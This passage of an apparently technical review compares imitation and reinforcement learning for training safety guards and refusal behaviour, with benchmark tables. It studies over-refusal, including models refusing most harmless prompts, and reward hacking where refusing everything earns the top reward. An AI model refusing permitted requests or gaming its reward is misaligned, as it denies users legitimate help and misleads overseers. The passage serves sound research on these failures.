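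The reward has one part for each of the guard's two labels. A correct safety label earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1, except that calling an action unsafe earns 0 if the screen leaves it unclear whether the action would complete a violation. The reward for blocking depends on timing:

| Moment | Guard blocks | Guard allows |
|---|---|---|
| Before blocking is justified | −1 | +1 |
| Blocking is justified but the violation has not yet happened | 0 | 0 |
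| The action would commit the violation | +2 | −2 |

In the earlier example of a misdirected money transfer, the guard would lose 2 points if it allowed the final confirmation.

The benchmark has 210 unsafe tasks, which contain 290 violations, and a harmless counterpart for each task. The results are in percent:

| Outcome | Qwen, SFT | Qwen, SFT + GRPO | LFM, SFT | LFM, SFT + GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
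| Violation labelled unsafe and blocked | 71.4 | 76.2 | 59.3 | 58.3 |
| Violation allowed | 19.0 | 20.3 | 22.8 | 30.0 |
| Guard blocked too early | 11.0 | 5.2 | 9.7 | 3.8 |
| Harmless task interrupted | 14.3 | 15.7 | 24.3 | 16.2 |

RL made the LFM guard interrupt far fewer harmless tasks, but it didn't reduce the Qwen guard's interruptions. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to the rollouts. After SFT, Qwen already allowed nearly every harmless step, and only 8% of its rollout groups on those steps contained different rewards, compared with 96% at steps where violations occurred. LFM still made many mistakes on harmless steps, so RL had more to correct. The two base models differ in other ways too, but the explanation fits how GRPO works, since it learns from differences in reward within a group.

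Errors too rare for RL to learn from can still matter in use. A guard that wrongly blocked 1% of harmless steps would interrupt about 14% of 15-step tasks. In training, most groups of answers sampled for harmless steps would contain no mistake.

Both guards let more violations through after RL, despite the double penalty for doing so. Before RL, Qwen blocked 81.0% of violations at the moment they occurred, and after RL it blocked 79.7%. LFM's share fell from 77.2% to 70.0%. These figures include violations that the guard blocked but labelled safe, which the first two rows leave out. Qwen's first row rises because RL made its safety labels agree more often with its blocks.

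RL improved timing most clearly, with both guards blocking too early about half as often as before, or less. On applications absent from training, the rate of early blocking also fell, from 12.7% to 5.9% for Qwen and from 11.3% to 4.4% for LFM. The share of violations that Qwen both labelled unsafe and blocked rose by 9.3 points on familiar applications but only 3.0 on new ones. Zhang and colleagues conclude that RL mostly refined knowledge the guards had already gained from SFT.

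Better supervision could account for some of the improvement in timing. The teacher blocked too early in 13.4% of cases, and a model that imitates it may do the same. The RL reward instead used annotated periods that ended at a verified violation. SFT on targets corrected to match those periods might also have reduced early blocking, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward.

### Where a reward can help

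These studies are broadly consistent with using imitation for examples that the model always gets wrong and reward for those it sometimes gets right, as the training formulas suggested. The formulas show where a reward can have an effect, but they don't show whether it works better there than further imitation.

The evidence on that point is mixed. In Sreedhar and colleagues' experiments, GRPO on examples with mixed results lowered average F1, while a second round of SFT with extra copies of difficult examples raised it slightly. GuardReasoner and DT-Guard improved with DPO on similar examples, but neither study compared DPO with SFT on those examples.

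A direct test would train one copy of the model with RL and another with SFT on the model's own correct answers, using only the examples with mixed results and the same amount of computation for each copy. Training a third copy with SFT on an equal number of randomly chosen examples would measure how much of the gain came from selecting examples with mixed results.

Selecting examples that the model answers inconsistently also carries a risk, because their labels may be wrong. Suppose a harmless request is labelled "unsafe", and six of a guard's eight rollouts correctly call it safe. GRPO with division gives each of those six an advantage of −0.58 and each of the two mistaken ones +1.73, so training pushes the guard towards the error. GuardReasoner's weighting would increase the influence of such an example, since most of the answers disagree with its label. People who rechecked GuardReasoner's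 apparent mistakes on benchmarks found wrong labels, so developers have good reason to check the labels of inconsistently answered training examples before rewarding agreement with them.

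## Applying policies that were not in the training data

Some developers argue that, beyond raising F1 by a point or two, RL teaches a guard to work out a verdict from whatever policy it receives, while imitation teaches it the labels of one policy. OpenAI says that rewarding its Safety Reasoner for agreeing with experts taught it to reason from the policy to the verdict. If RL does this better than imitation, developers might not have to retrain a guard whenever their rules change.

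Two results suggest that RL may help a guard apply policies that were not in its training data. When Chu and colleagues changed the rules of their games, RL improved performance and SFT lowered it. On unfamiliar datasets, the GSPR guard outperformed its SFT version by much more at identifying safety categories than at judging whether content was safe. But neither experiment tested whether a guard follows a new written safety policy.

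### Building the test

The simplest test of whether a classifier can apply new policies uses rules that never occur in its training data. But a classifier can pass much of this test without using the rules, because many rules forbid things that look wrong anyway. For example, it might flag a gym's chatbot for revealing a member's appointments even if it ignored the rule against it.

A stricter test has the guard judge the same item under two policies that require opposite verdicts. The film request is safe under the example policy but unsafe under the school's ban on discussing explosives. A guard that ignores the policy gives the same verdict both times, so its accuracy is 50%, but it never gets both verdicts in a pair right. Random guessing would get both right 25% of the time.

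In *LPG*, Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026) took items that broke a policy and deleted only the broken rules from the policy, which made "safe" the correct verdict. The untrained Qwen3-4B model switched to "safe" 64% of the time, or 82% when it reasoned first. DynaGuard-8B, which Hoover and colleagues had trained for custom policies with SFT and GRPO, switched only 36% of the time.

DynaGuard uses the policy to some extent, since its F1 fell from 56.6% to below 6% when the researchers removed all the rules. But shuffling the rules, which should not matter, lowered its accuracy on another test from 81.7% to 74.2%. RL therefore doesn't guarantee that a guard follows a policy closely. The deletion test also favours guards that tend to answer "safe", so a fairer version would also delete unrelated rules and check that the verdict stays "unsafe".

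### New rules for chatbots

Hoover and colleagues built DynaBench, the dataset behind DynaGuard, to train and test guard models on custom rules. They wrote about 500 rules, used language models to expand them to 5,000, and combined and paraphrased these into 40,000 training policies. The test set has 543 dialogues, and none of its rules occur in the training set.

Many of the rules have little to do with safety, such as a ban on giving discounts. In one test dialogue, the policy forbids tax-haven topics such as shell companies, and the chatbot recommends a Caribbean seller of seashells called Cayman Shells Ltd. The correct verdict is that the chatbot broke no rule. Other test policies explicitly permit content that ordinary guards might flag, such as anatomical terms in a medical setting.

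The table shows F1 for Qwen3-4B after different kinds of training. "Reasoning SFT" includes written reasoning in some of the targets.

| Training data | Training method | DynaBench (new rules) | WildGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 26.7% | 41.0% |
| DynaBench | SFT on 40,000 labels | 75.9% | 53.2% |
| DynaBench | Reasoning SFT on 40,000 examples, then GRPO on 11,000 | 75.4% | 68.0% |
| Four ordinary safety datasets | Same as above | 33.3% | 79.6% |
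| Equal mix of DynaBench and safety data | Same as above | 66.7% | 77.2% |
| Equal mix of DynaBench and safety data | Reasoning SFT on 80,000 examples, then GRPO on 11,000 | 71.8% | 74.5% |

Label-only SFT did as well on the new rules as reasoning SFT followed by GRPO. This is strong evidence against the claim that imitation can only teach the labels of one policy. The label-only model was trained on thousands of different policies, so memorising one set of rules would not have worked.

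The training data mattered far more than the training method. With the same method, replacing the safety datasets with DynaBench raised F1 on new rules by 42.1 points. On the safety datasets alone, SFT and GRPO together raised the model's score by only 6.6 points over the untrained model. RL did little to teach the model to follow policies when the training policies covered a narrow range.

Reasoning learned on fixed categories may make a classifier worse at applying new policies. GuardReasoner-8B, which learned to reason about a fixed set of safety tasks, scored 51.1% on DynaBench when it answered directly and 22.0% when it reasoned first.

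The WildGuard results are more favourable to reasoning and RL. WildGuard was a new domain for the models trained only on DynaBench, which had seen none of the safety datasets. Among these models, reasoning SFT plus GRPO beat label-only SFT by 14.8 points on WildGuard. But that recipe added written reasoning, RL and 11,000 RL examples together, and Hoover and colleagues did not report a model with reasoning SFT alone, so the experiment can't show which addition helped.

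DynaGuard's remaining errors also suggest that unfamiliar rules are only part of the difficulty. The 8-billion-parameter version was wrong on 73.4% of test cases that required factual knowledge, 60.7% of those with multi-clause rules and 53.4% of those that required counting. Its error rate on industry-specific policies was 1.4%.

### DynaBench scores before and after RL

Feng and colleagues examined the RL stage more directly with AdaGuard, which they trained on agents' action records, including pairs in which only the policy changed. They tested its SFT and RL versions on DynaBench, which has different rules. An "exact" answer names every broken rule and no others, or correctly reports no violation.

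| Model size (parameters) | F1, SFT | F1, SFT + RL | Exact, SFT | Exact, SFT + RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 62.32% | 60.71% | 43.83% | 44.94% |
| 4 billion | 73.15% | 71.82% | 63.35% | 63.72% |
| 8 billion | 74.49% | 76.05% | 67.40% | 70.72% |

RL raised F1 only for the largest model. Its accuracy rose by 2.0 points, or 11 of the 543 dialogues. A guard that flagged every dialogue would have an F1 of 65.9%, and by that standard the smallest model had barely learned the task, with or without RL.

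Exact answers improved at all three sizes, though only slightly for the two smaller models. This makes sense because the reward scored the whole list of broken rules, and naming the right rules is harder than noticing that something is wrong. Still, each result comes from a single run, and Feng and colleagues evaluated the SFT models earlier, with slightly different input processing. They call the comparison descriptive rather than a controlled estimate of what RL added.

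### Imitation with contradictory labels

Imitation can also teach a classifier to use the policy if the same content appears in training with different labels under different policies. In *CoPE*, Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025) trained a 9-billion-parameter model this way. For each of seven types of harm, they wrote a moderate policy and four stricter or more permissive versions. For some types, they also made small changes to definitions, such as removing one group from a list of protected groups.

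The same post could break one policy and comply with another, so a model that had only learned what hate speech usually looks like would get many of these training examples wrong. CoPE learned by imitation alone and outputs a single token, 0 or 1, with no reasoning.

Chakrabarti and colleagues tested CoPE on posts and policy versions held out of training. Its F1 on hate speech was 91%, compared with 87% for GPT-4o, a much larger general-purpose model that received the policy in its prompt. On sexual content, CoPE scored 89% and GPT-4o scored 82%. Both scored 88% on self-harm. CoPE's weakest result was 73% on harassment, where GPT-4o scored 30% because it missed most violations.

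These results show that a model trained by imitation to give direct verdicts can follow changes in a policy. They don't show how far this ability extends, because the model had trained on other versions of policies for the same seven harms. The researchers also made the policies unusually clear by revising each one until an automated labelling tool gave nearly the same labels under two different wordings. A vague policy would be harder to apply. CoPE had no RL-trained counterpart for comparison.

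Adding policy text to the training data is not enough to make a guard apply new policies well. *UniGuard* (2026) added policies to the training data of a 0.6-billion-parameter guard, taking them from the training set of PolicyGuardBench, another benchmark of custom rules. The guard's score on the PolicyGuardBench test rose from 64.78 to 70.26, but its scores on DynaBench and on ATBench, a test of agents' action records, barely changed. The range of policies in training seems to matter more than whether the guard is given policy text.

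### The same image under five policies

Studies of image guards have compared SFT and RL more closely. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (Piao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) introduces SafeEditBench, a test built from about 60 pairs of images. Each pair has an unsafe image and an edited copy that changes only the offending part, for example by turning a weapon into a camera.

People labelled every image under five policies, from L1, under which all the images are safe, to L5, under which even a couple embracing is unsafe. Google's Gemini generated these policies, according to the supplement to *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail*. The supplement also argues that RL should adapt better than SFT because RL disturbs the model's existing knowledge less.

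In one experiment, Piao and colleagues trained models on a single policy and tested them on all five. The scores below are F1 in percent, except for L1, where no image is unsafe, so they used accuracy. The right-hand columns show the average scores on the four policies not used in training.

| Training policy | Same policy: untrained | SFT | RL | Other four: untrained | SFT | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
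| L1 | 47.5 | 100 | 50.0 | 49.8 | 0 | 48.1 |
| L4 | 70.9 | 73.7 | 75.2 | 43.9 | 44.2 | 43.7 |
| L5 | 70.3 | 84.4 | 72.9 | 44.1 | 43.5 | 42.6 |

RL's advantage over SFT in the L1 result may reflect how little the RL model learned. The SFT model called everything safe, while the RL model kept most of its ability to apply the other policies. But the RL model's accuracy on L1 itself rose by only 2.5 points. Always answering "safe" would also have earned the full reward, so more effective RL on the same data might have led to the same failure.

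Training on a single policy, either L4 or L5, did not make the SFT or RL model noticeably better than the untrained model at applying the other policies. The two trained models differed by less than a point on those policies.

Piao and colleagues also compared their RL model, SafeGuard-VL-RL, with an existing SFT model, QwenGuard-7B. Both were trained on the training set of LlavaGuard, an earlier image-safety project.

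| Model | LlavaGuard's own test | UnsafeBench | SafeEditBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, untrained | 57.1 | 41.7 | 48.7 |
| QwenGuard-7B, SFT | 84.6 | 43.6 | 32.8 |
| SafeGuard-VL-RL | 71.8 | 62.4 | 45.6 |

The UnsafeBench result is the study's best evidence for RL. UnsafeBench has its own harm categories, and the RL model beat the SFT model on it by 18.8 points and the untrained model by 20.7. The training method may not explain the whole gap between the RL and SFT models, because QwenGuard writes a long structured answer and did so even when asked a simple multiple-choice question.

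On SafeEditBench, where the policy changes, RL scored 12.8 points higher than SFT but 3.1 points lower than the untrained model. RL did less damage than SFT, but it did not improve the model's ability to apply different policies.

Piao and colleagues recovered the loss by running RL on better data, consisting of edited image pairs. The SafeEditBench score rose to 49.4, only 0.8 points above the untrained model. With so few images, a gain that small does not establish an improvement.

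In Piao and colleagues' full recipe, RL followed SFT and raised the UnsafeBench score from 67.0 to 72.2. However, SFT had taught the model to describe harmful images, not to classify them, so RL was also its first training on safety verdicts. SFT on those verdicts would have been the right control. They don't report how the combined model did on SafeEditBench.

### Training directly on changes of verdict

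*PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses a larger image test to measure more clearly whether guards respond to policy changes. It pairs 265 images with different combinations of policies, producing 2,000 test cases, and 262 of the images are allowed in some cases and blocked in others. Guards earn credit on the main score for correctly changing their verdict when the policy changes.

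SafeGuard-VL-RL scored 4.0 out of 100, about the same as the untrained Qwen2.5-VL-7B at 4.8. Its ordinary F1 was 51.0%, so a guard can recognise many risky images and still fail to follow the policy.

Song and colleagues' own 7-billion-parameter guard scored 72.1 without any RL. They first used SFT with policies in random order and under random identifiers, so that the model could not rely on a rule's position or name. They then trained on pairs in which one policy blocked an image and another allowed it. Besides the usual imitation loss, they used a term of this form:

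loss = max(0, m − [s(unsafe | blocking policy) − s(unsafe | permitting policy)])

Here s is the model's score for the "unsafe" verdict and m is a chosen margin. If m is 1 and the score is 2.0 under the blocking policy and 1.8 under the other, the loss is 0.8, because the model hardly distinguishes the two policies. The loss reaches zero once the blocking policy's score is at least 1 point higher. Rewarding each verdict separately does not directly compare the policies.

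On 12 policies kept out of training, the guard still scored 70.4 for correctly changing its verdict. Its ordinary F1 was 67.0% on these policies, compared with 86.8% on familiar ones, so new definitions remained difficult. Song and colleagues did not train an RL model on the same pairs, so their result shows that a guard can learn to respond to a policy change without RL, but not that RL would have worked less well.

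### Choosing which policy applies

An agent guard may also have to find the relevant policy before applying it. The *RePolicy* guard reads short descriptions of the available policies, requests the full text of up to five, then judges the record of the agent's actions. During training, *RePolicy* shuffled the policies, changed their identifiers, and added irrelevant and fake ones.

GRPO raised the share of cases in which the guard retrieved the right policy from about 94.4% to 98.5%. Part of this improvement may come from requesting more policies, since the average number requested rose from about 1.9 to 3.2. The reward checked only whether the right policy was among those retrieved and didn't penalise extra ones. However, the guard chose fake policies less than 1% of the time, so it was not picking at random.

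Having the guard choose a policy also seems to have improved its verdicts. After RL, the full guard's average F1 was 88.15%, compared with 85.83% for a version without the policy-selection step. Removing the shuffling and other changes to the policy list lowered the full guard's score by only 0.7 points.

*RePolicy* reports no test on new policies, although its six benchmarks contain action records from outside the training set. RL's 1.2-point gain over SFT is therefore little evidence that RL helps a classifier apply new policies. The gain may also partly reflect extra data, because SFT used 5,000 examples and GRPO used 14,425. *RePolicy* also assumes that the policy library always contains a policy that applies.

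### OpenAI's policy-reading classifiers

OpenAI developed Safety Reasoner for internal use and later released gpt-oss-safeguard as an open version of the same approach. OpenAI's technical report compares the two gpt-oss-safeguard models with the general-purpose gpt-oss models they were trained from.

In the internal test, each model received several policies at once and had to classify the text correctly under all of them. The public test scores are F1 scores.

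| Model | All policies correct | OpenAI Moderation | ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1% | 78.7% | 75.9% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| Safety Reasoner | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |

The specialised training clearly helped, especially on the internal test. That test also magnifies small improvements because one mistake makes the whole answer wrong. OpenAI doesn't report how many policies it used, but if each item came with five and errors were independent, the larger model's rise from 32.5% to 46.3% would mean its accuracy on each policy rose from about 80% to 86%.

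These results can't show what RL added beyond imitation, because OpenAI compares the specialised models with models that had no such training and reports no version trained by SFT on the same expert labels. It also doesn't report whether the policies in the internal test were new to the models. The gains could come from the labels, the reward, familiarity with OpenAI's policies or a combination.

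OpenAI acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard. For a stable policy with that many labels, a dedicated classifier may be the better choice. A model that takes the policy as input, such as gpt-oss-safeguard, is more useful when the rules change often or labels are scarce.

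## Teaching an assistant when to refuse

An assistant that decides whether to answer a request is also applying a safety policy, but it gives its verdict as a response rather than a label. The response also has to be useful to the person who asked. Because a request can have many good answers or many good refusals, RL has a wider range of outputs to learn from here than when the output is only a verdict.

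The same freedom gives the assistant an easy way to earn reward, because refusing everything is perfectly safe.

### Scoring both kinds of error

Researchers measure refusal by counting how many harmful requests the assistant answers and how many harmless ones it refuses. The second count gives the false-refusal rate. XSTest includes both kinds of request.

As with guard models, a single accuracy figure does not show whether an assistant's errors are refusals of harmless requests or answers to harmful ones. On XSTest, where 200 of the 450 prompts are unsafe, an assistant that refused everything would score 44.4% and one that answered everything would score 55.6%, although neither would be distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones.

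A score based only on harmful requests is even less informative, because a model that refuses everything gets a perfect score. In *InvThink*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model by imitation on data that contained only refusals. The model gave no harmful answers on StrongREJECT, a benchmark of 313 harmful requests, but it refused 98% of XSTest's safe prompts. An 8-billion-parameter model trained with SFT and then RL also gave no harmful answers on StrongREJECT, but it refused only 36.1% of the safe prompts.

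Measuring both error rates still means classifying every response as either an answer or a refusal. An assistant can also give part of what the user wants, or decline and suggest something else, and OpenAI has tried to reward such responses in its more recent training.

### From refusing to answering within limits

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes the two-stage training behind o1. To make the imitation data, OpenAI put the relevant safety rules in a reasoning model's prompt, recorded its reasoning and answer, and then deleted the rules from the prompt. A model trained on these examples learns to recall the rules and reason about them without having them in the prompt. In the RL stage, a reward model with access to the rules provided an additional reward.

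OpenAI reports that o1 resisted more jailbreaks on StrongREJECT and refused fewer harmless XSTest prompts than GPT-4o and other companies' models. But o1 differs from those models in much more than its safety training, so the comparison can't show what either stage contributed.

*Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes* (2026) argues that safety rules written like code can make an assistant too strict. It gives the model example cases as well as rules, then applies RL to the model's own safety reasoning. The paper reports that the model refuses fewer harmless requests and resists attacks better, though some of the improvement may come from the example cases rather than RL.

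Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues write in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) that rule-based rewards, another OpenAI method from 2024, divide a policy into clauses to give more detailed feedback during RL. A refusal could then score well on one clause for withholding a recipe and badly on another for lecturing the user.

Yuan and colleagues made a larger change to the reward. Earlier training had taught OpenAI's assistants to either comply or refuse, depending on what the prompt suggested about the user's intent. The researchers illustrate the weakness of this approach with two requests for the same technical details about igniting a pyrotechnic charge from a distance. OpenAI's o3 fully answered the request that read like an engineering exercise and refused the one that sounded slightly more suspicious.

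Their replacement, called safe completion, judges the response instead of the request:

reward = helpfulness × safety

Both scores run from 0 to 1. The helpfulness score also covers indirect help, such as a well-explained refusal or a safe alternative. Suppose the film-maker asks for the exact firing details for a staged explosion, and the policy allows only general information. With invented scores, the rewards could be:

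| Response | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full technical details | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| General overview and advice to hire a licensed crew | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| Overview with one detail that slightly breaks the policy | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.63 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |

Refusing everything now earns very little, because a bare refusal is safe but unhelpful. However, multiplying the scores also lets a small violation earn slightly more than full compliance in this example, because the extra helpfulness outweighs the loss of safety. How often this happens in practice depends on how sharply the safety score falls for minor violations.

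To test the method, Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini, one to refuse and one to give safe completions, and kept the rest of the training the same. They used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT. The safe-completion model was safer on requests whose intent was unclear and about equally safe on clearly harmless and clearly malicious ones.

The largest gain in helpfulness came on malicious requests, where the average score for safe responses rose by more than 1 point on a scale from 1 to 4. A bare refusal scores 1 and a refusal that adds safety information scores 2, so much of the gain may come from better-written refusals rather than different decisions about what to refuse.

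Human reviewers compared the safe-completion model with the refusal-trained model on 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's responses safe, compared with 87% of the refusal-trained model's. They found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%.

This is a well-controlled test of the new training goal, but it doesn't isolate the effect of RL. The imitation stage also changed, from targets that either comply or refuse to targets that can also answer within limits. A model trained only on the new imitation targets would show how much the reward added.

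### The same safety data, different gains

Jia, Baracaldo and Liu (2025), in *Beyond SFT*, found that how much a model gains in safety from imitation depends heavily on the model. They used supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to train models on STAR-1, a dataset of safety reasoning distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and scored them on AttaQ, a set of adversarial questions, with 1 as the safest score. SFT raised the score of a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model from 0.37 to 0.76, but raised that of IBM's Granite-4.0-Tiny-Preview by only 0.02.

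Jia and colleagues suggest that the DeepSeek model gained more because the STAR-1 texts resembled its own writing. In support, they found that it predicted the texts more easily than Granite did. The starting score probably matters too. Qwen3-8B began at 0.73, and SFT on STAR-1 raised its score by 0.05. Granite also began above the DeepSeek model but finished below it, so Granite still had room to improve.

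The RL stage used the STAR-1 prompts without the target answers, and a general-purpose reward model scored each response. In the table, AttaQ and AIR-Bench measure safety, and the other benchmarks measure accuracy, in percent, on science questions (GPQA) and maths.

| Model and training | AttaQ | AIR-Bench | GPQA-Diamond | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 7B, untrained | 0.37 | 0.26 | 49.24 | 92.00 | 46.30 | 30.52 |
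| DeepSeek 7B, SFT | 0.76 | 0.59 | 47.54 | 91.80 | 46.88 | 31.87 |
| DeepSeek 7B, RL | 0.78 | 0.66 | 49.68 | 92.30 | 49.53 | 32.14 |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 0.73 | 0.40 | 59.53 | 96.40 | 74.22 | 40.57 |
| Qwen3-8B, SFT | 0.78 | 0.51 | 59.79 | 95.50 | 74.69 | 42.55 |
| Qwen3-8B, RL | 0.81 | 0.58 | 58.33 | 96.40 | 75.16 | 44.11 |

"Untrained" here means without the extra safety training. RL scored 0.02 to 0.03 higher than SFT on AttaQ and 0.07 higher on AIR-Bench. It also scored higher in seven of the eight reasoning comparisons.

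The choice of imitation data mattered much more than the choice between SFT and RL. Qwen3-8B scored 0.49 on AttaQ when trained on another safety dataset, SafeChain, which is 0.29 lower than when it was trained on STAR-1. This gap is about ten times as large as the one between SFT and RL. Training length may explain part of it, because the model made five passes over STAR-1 and only one over SafeChain.

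Jia and colleagues also argue that safety SFT damages reasoning, but this was mainly a problem with datasets other than STAR-1. SFT on STAR-1 never lowered a reasoning score by more than 1.7 points and raised five of the eight. SFT on another dataset, R2D-R1, lowered Qwen3-8B's AIME 2024 score by 14.2 points.

To see how training changed the DeepSeek model's reasoning, the researchers measured its uncertainty about the next word at turning points such as "wait" and "but". On harmful requests, average uncertainty was 0.24 bits before training, 0.12 after SFT and 0.09 after RL. On maths problems, it was 3.12 before training, 2.73 after SFT and 3.00 after RL. The researchers conclude that RL suppresses unsafe lines of thought while leaving the model free to explore maths problems. However, a simple habit of refusing would also lower uncertainty on harmful requests.

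The safety scores can't rule out such a habit. The AIR-Bench score is the share of risky requests that the model refuses, so a model that refused everything would score 1.0. The reasoning scores show that the RL models still answer maths and science questions, but those questions don't sound dangerous. A test such as XSTest would show whether the extra refusals also covered requests like the film-maker's.

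### What refusing everything earns

The model that Kim and colleagues trained with RL lists possible harms, their consequences and ways to prevent them before it answers. Its GRPO reward, however, depends only on the final response:

reward = 1 − the highest risk score from OpenAI's moderation service

The service scores the response separately for each category of harm. This reward does not measure whether the response helps the user. In a second version, Kim and colleagues subtract 0.3 if the model refuses a request that a safety judge labels safe.

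To see the difference, suppose half of the training requests are harmless. A refusal has a safety score of 0.99, a good answer to a harmless request 0.95, and an answer to a harmful request 0.45. The average rewards for three fixed ways of behaving would then be:

| Behaviour | Safety score only | With the 0.3 penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything | 0.99 | 0.84 |
| Refuses only harmful requests | 0.97 | 0.97 |
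| Answers everything | 0.70 | 0.70 |

Without the penalty, refusing everything gets the highest reward. Its lead is only 0.02, but GRPO can magnify it. Suppose the model samples three good answers to the film request and one refusal, and the refusal scores 0.04 more than each answer. After GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, the refusal's advantage is +1.73 and each answer's is −0.58. A gap of 0.4 would produce the same advantages, because the division removes the size of the gap. With the penalty, the refusal's reward drops to 0.69 and the signs reverse, so the update makes answering more likely.

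The penalty only outweighs a safety difference of less than 0.3. If the moderation service assigned a risk score of 0.35 to a legitimate answer about staging an explosion, that answer would earn 0.65, less than the 0.69 for refusing. The penalty is therefore least effective for harmless requests whose answers look dangerous, which are the ones the assistant is most likely to refuse.

The other limit is that the penalty has no effect when all four rollouts in a group are refusals, because it then lowers their rewards equally. A model that refused a harmless request 98% of the time would produce four refusals in 92% of its groups, so RL would be a slow way to repair the refusal-only model.

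The penalty had a small measured effect. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the false-refusal rate on XSTest fell from 36.1% to 32.0%, while the refusal rate on harmful requests fell from 92.7% to 92.0%. On the full benchmark, this means the model refused about ten fewer harmless requests and answered one or two more harmful ones. That trade-off is favourable, but the changes are small enough that chance could explain them, and the model still refused almost a third of the harmless requests.

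Changing the imitation stage can have a larger effect. *DeShortcut-Align* (2026) trains reasoning models not to rely on superficial features of a prompt when deciding whether to refuse. Models trained with its version of SFT had an average false-refusal rate of 33.67%, compared with 48.67% for standard SFT. RL did not remove the dependence on superficial features. When the prompt template changed, safety performance fell by an average of 6.54 points for models trained with GRPO and 17.41 points for models trained with PPO, an older RL method.

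The XSTest results for InvThink don't show what RL adds to imitation because they compare two rewards, and the 98% false-refusal rate after SFT alone comes from a different base model. SFT alone and SFT followed by RL were compared on the same base model only for harmful requests. On TRIDENT, a test of unethical requests in finance, law and medicine, average harmfulness on a scale from 1 to 5 fell from 1.58 after SFT to 1.22 after SFT and RL.

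That improvement depended on the reward. When Kim and colleagues replaced the moderation service's risk scores with yes-or-no judgments from WildGuard, the model scored 1.62 after RL, slightly worse than after SFT alone. They explain that a yes-or-no reward can't rank responses that are all acceptable. The finer risk scores gave RL more to learn from, but they also let a slightly safer refusal score higher than a good answer.

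### Making uncertain refusals reliable

RL may produce a new behaviour only some of the time, and imitation can then make it consistent. *CHASE* (Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on about 800 harmful requests that it already refused and about 800 disguised ones that it answered. Complying earned a reward of 0, and any refusal earned at least 0.55. After RL with GRPO, the model refused 48% of the disguised requests, up from 0%.

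A model that refuses about half the time offers little protection against a user who keeps trying. If each attempt had an independent 48% chance of refusal, the chance of five refusals in a row would be 2.5%.

To make the refusals more reliable, Markasserithodi and colleagues sampled several responses to each disguised request from the RL-trained model and kept the best refusal. If the model never refused a request, they used a refusal written by another language model. They then fine-tuned the model on these refusals, mixed with refusals of undisguised requests and helpful answers to ordinary ones. This is a version of rejection sampling in which RL first makes the desired outputs common enough to collect.

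They conclude that the model discovers the refusals during RL and that SFT makes them consistent. This sequence is plausible, but their attack tests compare the final model with the original one, so it is unknown how much SFT contributed.

The RL stage contained no harmless requests, so refusing everything would have earned a reward of at least 0.55 every time. The final model refused none of 100 ordinary harmless requests, but it answered only 44.4% of XSTest's safe prompts. It answered 8% of the safe prompts about violence in games, fiction and similar settings. Many of the disguised requests had used fictional framing, so the model seems to have learned to treat fiction itself as a warning sign and would probably refuse the film-maker's request.

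### Which errors fell and which moved

The XSTest results for these models show the trade-off between the two errors:

| Model and training | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, 7B Qwen: SFT on refusals only | 98.0% | 0% |
| Markasserithodi and colleagues, 8B Llama: GRPO, then SFT | 55.6% | 1.0% |
| Kim and colleagues, 8B Qwen: SFT, then GRPO on safety only | 36.1% | 7.3% |
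| Kim and colleagues, 8B Qwen: SFT, then GRPO with the penalty | 32.0% | 8.0% |

From top to bottom, false refusals fall and harmful answers rise. Only the two versions of the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model are directly comparable, but no model is better than another on both measures.

The clearest effect of RL was that assistants answered fewer harmful requests. This happened for both models that Jia and colleagues compared in detail, for InvThink when the reward was a detailed risk score, and for the disguised requests in CHASE. In CHASE, however, RL appears to have replaced some errors with others: the assistant answered fewer harmful requests disguised as fiction but refused more harmless requests about fiction. Jia and colleagues' results don't show whether the same thing happened with their models.

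There is much less evidence that RL reduces false refusals. The InvThink penalty prevented a few of them but led to slightly more harmful answers. OpenAI's o1 results suggest that an assistant can reduce both kinds of error at once, but they don't separate the effect of RL from that of the imitation stage or the stronger underlying model. To credit RL with fewer false refusals, researchers would need to compare it with SFT on the same harmless but dangerous-sounding requests, with good answers as the SFT targets.

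## When the reward stops tracking correct decisions

RL increases whatever the reward measures, and the reward is only a proxy for good decisions. An assistant rewarded only for safety can score well by refusing everything. A guard model can also get more reward without making better decisions, and this is often harder to notice because most of its verdicts still look right.

### Lucky guesses

A reward based only on the verdict also rewards bad reasoning that happens to reach the right verdict. Suppose a guard reasons soundly in 60% of its rollouts and always labels those correctly. In the other 40%, it reasons badly and gets the label right half the time by chance. Then 80% of all rollouts earn the reward, and a quarter of the rewarded ones contain unsound reasoning.

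Guessing pays less when there are more possible answers:

| Possible answers | Lucky rollouts | Rewarded rollouts | Unsound share of rewarded rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 80% | 25% |
| 5 | 8% | 68% | 12% |
| 20 | 2% | 62% | 3% |

With two labels, RL still favours sound reasoning, because sound reasoning earns an average reward of 1 and guessing earns 0.5. With 20 possible answers, guessing earns only 0.05, so the reward distinguishes sound reasoning from guessing much more clearly.

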